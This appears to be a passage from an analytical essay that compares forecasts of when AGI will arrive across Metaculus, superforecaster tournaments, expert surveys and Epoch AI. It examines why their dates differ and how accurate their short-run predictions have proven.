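Timing does not explain the gap on 31 October. Neither group had seen ChatGPT by then, and the two had much the same news but drew different conclusions from it. According to Alexander, the weak Metaculus median fell sharply around April 2022, when Google published its language model PaLM, and neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 affected it much. PaLM was evidence that larger models would keep getting better. A month later, DeepMind published Gato, a single model that could play Atari games, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. XPT participants knew about these developments too. One team cited Gato, and another noted that the weak Metaculus median had moved six years closer that year.

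### Who answered

Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and 80,000 Hours thinks those who forecast AGI are unusually interested in AI. Samotsvety says its own forecast has the same problem, since members who consider AI important may have been more likely to take part. This self-selection would bias the forecasts if people become interested in AI because they already expect AGI soon. But if they expect AGI soon because they have studied the evidence, excluding them would make the forecasts less accurate. We can't tell from the published numbers which is true.

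It is also unclear whether knowing more about AI leads to earlier dates. The XPT's nine AI experts and the full group of 23 or 24 experts who answered both gave 2046 for "advanced AI", though most of the full group specialised in other fields, such as nuclear weapons or biology. Many of these experts came from organisations that work on existential risk, where early dates for AGI are common, so their shared background may matter more than technical knowledge. AI researchers in general, who are surely better informed about the technology than the average Metaculus user, gave a date of 2060 for HLMI that summer.

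Differences in forecasting skill don't explain the disagreement either. Samotsvety's forecasters and the XPT superforecasters both had excellent records on short-run questions, yet Samotsvety gave 2041 and the superforecasters gave 2060 in forecasts made less than three months apart. Samotsvety's test for AGI, against a well-informed person with expert help, was hardly easier to pass than the XPT's. The tournament's early results also don't favor forecasting skill over AI knowledge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts performed equally well overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

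### Recent progress and the long record

Some XPT participants knew about the Metaculus forecasts and thought they were too early. One team, quoted by Hadshar, noted that Metaculus's strong question, for which the forecast was then 2043, was harder than the XPT question, so Metaculus users would presumably give the XPT question an earlier date. Most of the team still preferred a later date, because they thought Metaculus users were underestimating how hard it is for one system to learn several very different tasks. Another team cited an argument that Metaculus forecasts are too optimistic about technology in general.

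The teams had other reasons to expect a long wait. Several thought that AGI would take at least one new breakthrough, not just larger models. Others pointed out that most human behaviour isn't recorded anywhere a model could learn from it, or that spending on training couldn't keep growing so quickly. One team observed that rapid progress looks the same whether or not it is about to level off. Some also expected a delay because AI developers might never bother with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a problem that also affects the weak Metaculus question.

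Participants on the other side replied that one system, Gato, could already do very different tasks, and that AI researchers had recently passed milestones sooner than expected. They also favoured deferring to people who had studied the question for a long time, such as Cotra, and to Metaculus, which had a good record. The argument from Metaculus's record is fairly weak because that record came mainly from short-run questions. The sceptics' appeal to past optimism has a similar problem, since their main example was the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and one person's failed predictions are not much evidence about a crowd's.

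Many of these arguments stem from a choice about which evidence to start from. One team said that its members who forecast early dates extrapolated from the progress of the previous year or two, while the others looked back over about 75 years in which people had repeatedly expected AI too soon.

A simple rule shows how much this choice matters. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of something that has never happened from how long people have waited for it. After n years without success, the chance of success within the next m years is

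m / (n + m + 1)

With n = 75 in 2022, Laplace's rule gives about 10% by 2030, 27% by 2050 and 51% by 2100. Samotsvety's forecasts for the same years were 31%, 63% and 81%. Samotsvety says some of its members still gave substantial weight to the rule and similar methods, but the group had moved towards imagining AI progress year by year and asking what might slow it down. The superforecasters can't simply have been applying the rule, because they gave only a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

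One XPT team found the same contrast in figures from Holden Karnofsky's essays on when to expect transformative AI. Cotra's model gave about a 50% chance by 2055, while a method based mainly on how long researchers had tried without success gave 13% by 2060.

Both starting points have weaknesses. Laplace's rule treats 1960 and 2022 as equally good opportunities to invent AGI, although developers had vastly more computing power in 2022. Extrapolating from recent progress can make a forecast unstable. Alexander recounts that the Metaculus median for weak AGI started at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, rose most of the way back for no obvious reason, and then fell again in 2022.

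The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports the same division in a follow-up project from April and May 2023. Over eight weeks, 11 people who were very worried about AI debated 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Both groups thought AI would very likely surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100, with medians of 88% for the worried group and 90% for the sceptics. But the worried group predicted that AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics predicted 2450.

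The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group trusted such arguments more and started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Each group could summarise the other's case well, and neither changed its mind much, so the disagreement probably wasn't a misunderstanding. The organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly about extinction, so the 405-year gap isn't typical of forecasters.

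### The lack of feedback

Nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI in 2040 or 2060 against the outcome, as weather forecasters can within days. None of these sources had a way around this. Even the XPT's reciprocal scoring could only compare forecasts with each other.

Karger and colleagues think the lack of feedback helps explain why months of debate in the XPT changed so little. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their view when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. They found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about long-run risks, but not about short-run ones, and overestimated how worried others were. This finding concerns the risk from AI rather than its arrival date, but the reasoning applies to both. The lack of feedback can prolong a disagreement, but it doesn't explain why the superforecasters settled on a late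 date and Metaculus users on an early one.

### How much each explanation accounts for

Across the full range of dates, forecasts differ mostly because of which event the question asks about and how it describes that event. Within a single survey, the dates for high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor are about 70 to 100 years apart. Superforecasters' odds by 2070 range from better than even to 3.8%, depending on the event and its description. Nobody knows how much of this variation reflects real differences between the events and how much comes from people making up answers on the spot.

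The gap of at least 20 years between Metaculus and the XPT superforecasters is most likely due to how the forecasters weighed recent progress against the long record. Self-selection is part of this explanation, since people impressed by recent progress are more likely to spend their time forecasting AGI. This conclusion rests partly on elimination, because differences in definitions, format and timing don't explain the gap.

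Answer format has the next largest effect, a difference of 17 years in the 2023 survey. Timing follows, as forecasts made before and after ChatGPT differ by up to 13 years. Incentives come last because no source gives a way to estimate their effect in years.

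## Which forecasts have held up, and has the gap closed?

Nobody can score the AGI dates yet, but the same groups also forecast exam results, benchmark scores and other short-run outcomes, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. Most of the groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics and coding, and in the XPT the superforecasters underestimated it by more than the experts did. Superforecasters now give about the same AGI date as experts, while Metaculus users still expect AGI more than a decade earlier than either group.

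### Short-run accuracy in the XPT

The 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025 included four on AI tests. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU has exam questions from 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests how well a model understands long texts. The fourth question was when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports how likely each group had thought the actual results were:

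| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups thought these results unlikely, but the experts' probability for each was two to four times the superforecasters'. The four results aren't independent, because language models improving faster than expected probably explains them all. The evidence in the experts' favour is therefore considerably weaker than the ratio of about 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying the four together.

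Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, but experts did worse on some climate technologies. For example, machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Because the overall score includes these climate questions, it doesn't show that superforecasters were as accurate as experts on AI.

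Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, perhaps enough to beat the first rule but not the second. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Extending a trend isn't enough to predict when AGI will arrive, because somebody has to decide what point on the trend counts as AGI.

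The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, so the organisers could not use accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust, as they had hoped to do. The next batch of questions, including whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists, resolves in 2030.

### Milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

The AI Impacts surveys also had questions about narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and winning at poker. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year, whether or not it chose to.

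Levermore (2023) checked 32 of the 2016 forecasts in February 2023. The researchers had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and Levermore judged that ten were. The researchers' median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, which is the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The score would have been about 0.27 if every date had been 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if every date had been 1.5 times closer.

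Ten tasks out of 32 is 31%, and someone who gave every task a 31% chance would have scored 0.215, only slightly worse than the researchers' 0.21. But nobody could have known that figure of 31% in 2016, so the researchers deserve credit for judging the overall pace well. When Levermore randomly swapped the forecasts between tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, which suggests the researchers also had some idea of which tasks would come first.

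Deciding whether AI had reached a milestone took some judgement, and Levermore thought it could have reached anywhere from seven to 15 milestones. One commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* wanted to count explaining moves in a game as reached, because ChatGPT had explained its chess moves well until it started making impossible moves.

AI had advanced faster than expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. For instance, the 2016 respondents had given AI a 50% chance of being able to fold laundry within five and a half years, but Levermore judged that this was not yet feasible.

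Alexander called the accuracy of the 2016 survey "mind-boggling" but lost much of his admiration after the next one. One example is the milestone of writing clear, efficient Python code for basic algorithms, such as sorting a list, from a specification and a few examples. In 2016 the median respondent gave it an even chance by 2026. Levermore counted it as met by February 2023, some six months after the 2022 survey. According to 80,000 Hours, the 2022 respondents still expected it around 2027, and the 2023 respondents around 2025.

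Other tasks showed the same pattern as Python. Grace and colleagues compared later forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey, and 15 had moved further into the future. This fits Alexander's suspicion that many respondents answered without much thought.

The dates for mathematics look worse. In 2016 the median respondent gave AI an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, by 2051. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025, so 2051 now looks far too late. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that the 2023 respondents put solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away, or about 2050.

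In 2025, the median expert on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Helping is an easier standard than the survey's, which requires the machine to work "without more input from humans", so LEAP's much earlier date is not directly comparable.

HLMI covers every task, so fast progress in mathematics doesn't show that the 2023 respondents' HLMI date of 2047 is too late. The survey also had a milestone for installing the electrical wiring in a new house, and a machine that proves theorems may be no closer to doing that.

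### Metaculus's record on AI questions

Metaculus users have forecast AI questions better than chance, but less accurately than questions on other subjects. In 2023, Metaculus staff analysed 152 resolved AI questions. On the 64 yes-or-no questions, the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.207 (lower is better). For the 88 questions about dates or quantities, they used a similar score that compares the whole probability curve with the outcome. The community scored 0.096, much better than the 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the permitted range. The staff cautioned that a good record across all the questions doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast on any particular one.

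Earlier, *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) had found weak evidence that users expected AI progress too soon. For 41 questions on whether a development would happen by a given date, the forecasts implied that about 17 would happen, but 11 did. Users were also overconfident when forecasting quantities. Only two of 16 results fell inside the range that users had given a 50% chance of containing the answer, when about eight should have.

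Open Philanthropy (2023), a grantmaker that had paid for a Metaculus tournament on AI, looked at 69 resolved questions from the tournament. Users underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors roughly cancelled, so the forecasts showed no overall bias. Accuracy was no worse for questions about two years out than for shorter ones, but that is weak evidence about the accuracy of a forecast for 2040. Most of the tournament's questions resolved before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

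Metaculus users also tried to predict how AGI forecasts would change. In Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), they predicted the date top forecasters would give for AGI in July 2022. The community expected May 2035, but the top forecasters' date was June 2030, earlier than the range the community thought most likely.

### Early and late dates did equally well in 2025

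If people who expect AGI soon understand AI better, they should also forecast its near future better. A survey for 2025 made it possible to test this, because its 421 participants gave both forecasts for the year and dates for HLMI. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. They were hardly a typical sample, since most were junior AI professionals who had heard of the survey through the newsletter or social media posts of a group called AI Digest.

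Epoch AI found that the forecasters' median predictions for benchmarks were quite good. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they predicted 40% and the best result was 40.7%. Their predictions were too low on a cybersecurity test (62% predicted, 82% achieved) and too high on a test of fixing real software bugs (88% predicted, 80.9% achieved). They made their largest error on revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion annualised when the companies reached $30.4 billion.

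Participants who expected HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Epoch AI gives a good reason why the two groups might be similarly accurate. Some people expect AGI late because they think high benchmark scores are weak evidence that AI can do real jobs, so they can predict the same scores as everyone else and still give a date decades later.

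Forecasters who expected AGI early didn't do badly. Ajeya Cotra finished third. The AI Futures Project, known for a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027, reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that three of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413.

### How the Metaculus dates have moved

The median forecast on the strong question is now 25 years earlier than in January 2022, but nearly all of that change had happened by early 2025.

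| Date of the reading | Median for the strong question | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 2055 | about 33 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | about 17 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5 |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | 7½ |
| 26 October 2026 | November 2030 | 4 |
| 6 December 2026 | April 2030 | 3½ |

In February 2025, the middle half of Metaculus users' probability for AGI's arrival ran from October 2026 to April 2038. By October 2025, that whole range had moved later, and the median had slipped by three years. The median has since moved almost all the way back, and the latest one, 15 April 2030, is within two weeks of the February 2025 median.

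The Metaculus community's forecast date for AGI was earlier in 2025 than in 2022, but it moved later during 2025, so the apparent trend depends on the period examined. Users do seem to have become more certain. The middle half of their probability covered almost 17 years in October 2025 and less than nine a year later.

The median forecast for Metaculus's weak AGI question has been moving later. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026, down from October 2042 about a year earlier. January 2026 passed without the question resolving. The median had moved to 11 December 2026 by December 2024, and to 3 September 2027 by 26 October 2026.

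A missed median isn't necessarily a bad forecast, since users gave the event only an even chance of happening by that date. Oddly, though, a quarter of the probability in the October 2026 reading lay before 23 September 2026, a date already more than a month past. Some users had probably left old forecasts in place, and others may have thought that an existing system could already pass the tests but nobody had run them yet.

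### What experts and superforecasters expect now

LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public since June 2025. Its wave of 20 April to 11 May 2026 included a question on AGI, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes. AGI here means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

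- in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks;
- running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panellists forecast whether more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, in what year they would agree. That year could differ from the year such a system arrives, because the panel might agree too early or take a while to agree after a system qualifies.

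The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming agreement happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Those years leave out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century, whereas the Metaculus median includes the chance that AGI comes very late. To compare the two, multiply the conditional probabilities by 0.8:

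P(agreement by year t) = 0.8 × P(agreement by year t, if it happens before 2100)

The experts' unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between their 50% point in 2050 and their 75% point in 2065, so their unconditional median is around 2057. This is approximate because it combines group medians instead of each person's answers and assumes a straight line between the two years. By the same method, the experts gave about a 20% chance by 2039, nine years after the Metaculus median for the strong question.

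Hadshar reported that superforecasters in the XPT dated "advanced AI" 14 years later than experts did, but on LEAP superforecasters give a date three years earlier than experts. Superforecasters also gave the earlier date on a question about software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. They expected AI to complete 80% of such tasks by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030.

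The LEAP panel differs from the XPT group, though, and its experts include economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists. There is better evidence that superforecasters have changed their minds, because 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same LEAP question twice, nine months apart. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose by 0.20 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39, which brought the two groups close together.

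The gap with Metaculus has narrowed much less. In October 2022, the superforecasters' date was 20 years later than the strong question's median. The LEAP superforecasters' date of 2047 is 17 years later than the question's latest median, and allowing for the chance of no agreement this century would widen the gap again. But differences in definition may explain more of the gap than they did in 2022. LEAP's definition leaves out robotics but requires AI to outperform excellent professionals in every desk job, which is probably much harder than passing the Metaculus exams.

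LEAP's experts may also still be underestimating AI. In late 2025, their median forecast was that AI would solve 33% of the hardest problems in a coding benchmark by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that 33% was five of the 15 problems, and that earlier models had together already solved three, so the jump was smaller than it looked.

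Eli Lifland, who has forecast with Samotsvety and works at the AI Futures Project, had a newer median of around 2031, according to Epoch AI. That is earlier than any of the eight dates behind Samotsvety's 2041. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published an update titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research, is different from AGI, but Metaculus users cite the update as one reason to expect AGI sooner.

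### Did Epoch AI trust the right sources?

In early 2023, Epoch AI asked its staff how much they trusted the main forecasts and averaged their answers into weights, with one set for forecasts based on judgement and another for formal models.

| Judgement-based forecast | Weight | Chance of TAI or AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 60% |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 63% |
| Cotra's 2022 update | 0.17 | 60% |
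| Holden Karnofsky | 0.12 | 44% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 0.08 | 40% |

Among the models, Cotra's biological anchors received 50% of the weight. Tom Davidson's model, which starts from how long researchers have tried to build AGI without success, received 28%.

The low weight for AI Impacts looks reasonable in hindsight, because the 2022 respondents expected AI to write Python code much later than it did. Metaculus's record on AI is only decent. Samotsvety's weight of 0.40 is harder to justify, because the group's main qualification was its accuracy on short-run questions, and in the XPT that kind of accuracy was not correlated with views on long-run risk. Giving biological anchors half the weight is also hard to justify from what has happened since, because Cotra's forecasts were close on spending and the price of computing but far too low on algorithmic progress.

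The weights made little difference to the combined judgement-based forecast. Epoch AI converted each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), and took their weighted geometric mean, which gave a 57% chance by 2050. Equal weights would have given about 53%. The formal models disagreed far more, with medians ranging from 2052 to after the year 3000, so their combined median of 2089 depended heavily on which ones the staff trusted.
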